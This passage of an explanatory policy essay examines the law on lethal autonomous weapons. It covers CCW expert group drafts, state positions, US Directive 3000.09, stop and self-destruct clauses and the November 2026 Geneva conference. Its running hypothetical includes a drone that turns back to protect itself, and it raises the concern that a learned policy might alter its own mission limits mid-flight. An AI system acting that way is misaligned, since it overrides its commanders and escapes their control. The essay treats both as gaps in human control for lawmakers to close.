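Russia argues that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Türkiye told the expert group that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond that law, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

Critics sometimes underrate this position. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm and take precautions apply whatever technology an army uses. If nobody can use a weapon without breaching those duties, using it is already illegal. If the commander of the second drone had reason to expect a bus, the attack was unlawful under existing law. Rules written for today's software might also become outdated, or prohibit a future system that would protect civilians better.

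Israel made a narrower argument about a draft ban on using these weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited. According to 한겨레21, its delegation said that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment of the expected harm from the information available before the attack, and doesn't make foreseeing the weapon's effects a separate condition for lawful use. The United States objected that the clause repeated another one. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection and only restated existing law.

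The weak point in relying on existing law is the phrase "information available". If the commander had no reason to expect a bus and the policy couldn't detect one, the attack might break no rule. Existing law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a policy's blind spots, how long a drone may search on old information, or whether anyone must be able to call it off. A careful army would answer these questions in its own procedures, so a treaty would matter most for armies that don't. JURIST reports that most governments at the November 2026 conference maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

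### Is the term too vague?

Critics object that "meaningful" has no threshold. One government can use the term for a commander who approves a mission, and another for an operator who approves every shot, so both can endorse it without agreeing on how much control it requires. An engineer can't test a drone against it, and a court might struggle to apply it.

Panama's delegate replied in September that human control is neither new nor vague, because states have discussed it in depth for more than ten years. Long discussion doesn't guarantee a clear answer. A better reply is that the law of war already depends on open terms, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, which lawyers have clarified case by case. States have also broken control into specific measures. The expert group's December 2025 draft asked them to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation,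 and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.

Even that list contains no numerical limits, such as a maximum area or time. The ICRC's delegate pointed this out and argued that states therefore had no reason to weaken it further. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The delegates understood one another but disagreed about how much the text should bind them.

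Some of the vagueness is also recent. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer required states to make the weapons' effects adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. A version of this requirement was back in the draft by June. In September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear, according to 한겨레21. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for learning systems, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The final report does not use any of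 the four terms.

Traceability matters in practice for the two drones, because an investigator couldn't have learned why the first one turned back without a record of the radar warning and the policy's inputs.

### The American directive

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, "appropriate" is a flexible term, and judgement can mean broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control of it. This standard is no more precise than "meaningful human control", and it fits the view that people exercise control mainly in design and command.

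A more concrete provision requires a weapon to complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose the commander gave each drone 20 minutes and a 2 km stretch of road. If the launcher drove off that stretch, the drone would have to stop or ask. A run-time monitor could enforce this without relying on the policy's reward. But the second drone found its launcher within those limits, so they would not have stopped it unless the commander had also required the road to be clear of civilian vehicles and the drone had been able to check. The limits also don't cover an aircraft that turns back to save itself, as the first drone did.

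The directive also requires that, if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. Jamming can therefore stop it from receiving new targets, but the provision doesn't require it to abandon one the operator has already selected. If the operator selected the launcher before the bus arrived, a jammed drone could still fire.

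Fully autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before anyone uses them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, when the military need is urgent. The directive is a department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or any other country.

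It may already be doing so. The president's June 2026 memorandum set a September 3 deadline for an update. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, and a new version may change any of these provisions.

### What the expert group wrote about stopping a weapon

The December 2025 draft, on which the expert group had reached provisional consensus, dealt with stopping the weapons in a single clause. It called for states to make sure people could switch the weapons off "in a timely manner", "and/or" to build in a way for the weapons to destroy or disable themselves.

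Because the clause says "and/or", a drone with a timer that destroys it after an hour would satisfy it, even if the drone had no receiver for a stop order. The draft also doesn't define "timely". For the second drone it would have meant within four seconds, while for a weapon that has been dormant for a week it might mean within a day. An operator would usually want a less drastic option than deactivation, such as ordering the drone to hold fire and keep circling until the bus has gone.

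A neighbouring clause would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its mission limits without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This matters for a learned policy because a commander's pre-flight limits are of little use if the software can change them in flight.

The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, points out that the wording depends on what a system is *capable* of. Read literally, it might cover individual sensors and analysis software that could feed into an attack. It would also seem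 to cover both drones in the example, even with a stop button, since they can fire if the operator does nothing.

The report dropped much of the detail on control. 한겨레21 lists several deletions, including the ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, the limit on the number of autonomous engagements, and the clause against a weapon changing its own mission limits. The report also dropped a requirement to review weapons after modifications that affect targeting, even though retraining a policy is such a modification.

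States also argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Greece's delegate could accept the second version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Israel preferred it because the first might suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Britain's delegate also supported it, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. A run-time monitor, for example, is a non-human control. It can be an excellent safeguard, but it can't judge whether destroying a launcher justifies the loss of a bus.

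Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report didn't reflect all the progress states had made, but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. They work by consensus, so any one can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. Løvold favours a treaty and describes the outcome as a failure, but gives the most detailed account of how the text changed.

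By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday night, supporters of a treaty dropped the promise of a protocol and offered instead to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

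The conference therefore gave the expert group no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when drafting ends. JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

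The same report cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. The coalition's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves out "open to". A government willing to negotiate hasn't necessarily decided to accept the result, so there may be fewer than 98 firm supporters.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable. The group's previous mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without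 prejudging its nature". Moving from elements to an instrument is progress, but its nature is still undecided, and the United States or Russia can still veto a binding version in 2028.

Countries that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would have many potential partners, since 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Such a treaty could require a working stop order for every armed drone. But the United States and Russia never joined the mine and cluster munition treaties and would probably stay out of this one too, so two of the largest developers of armed drones would remain free to set their own rules.
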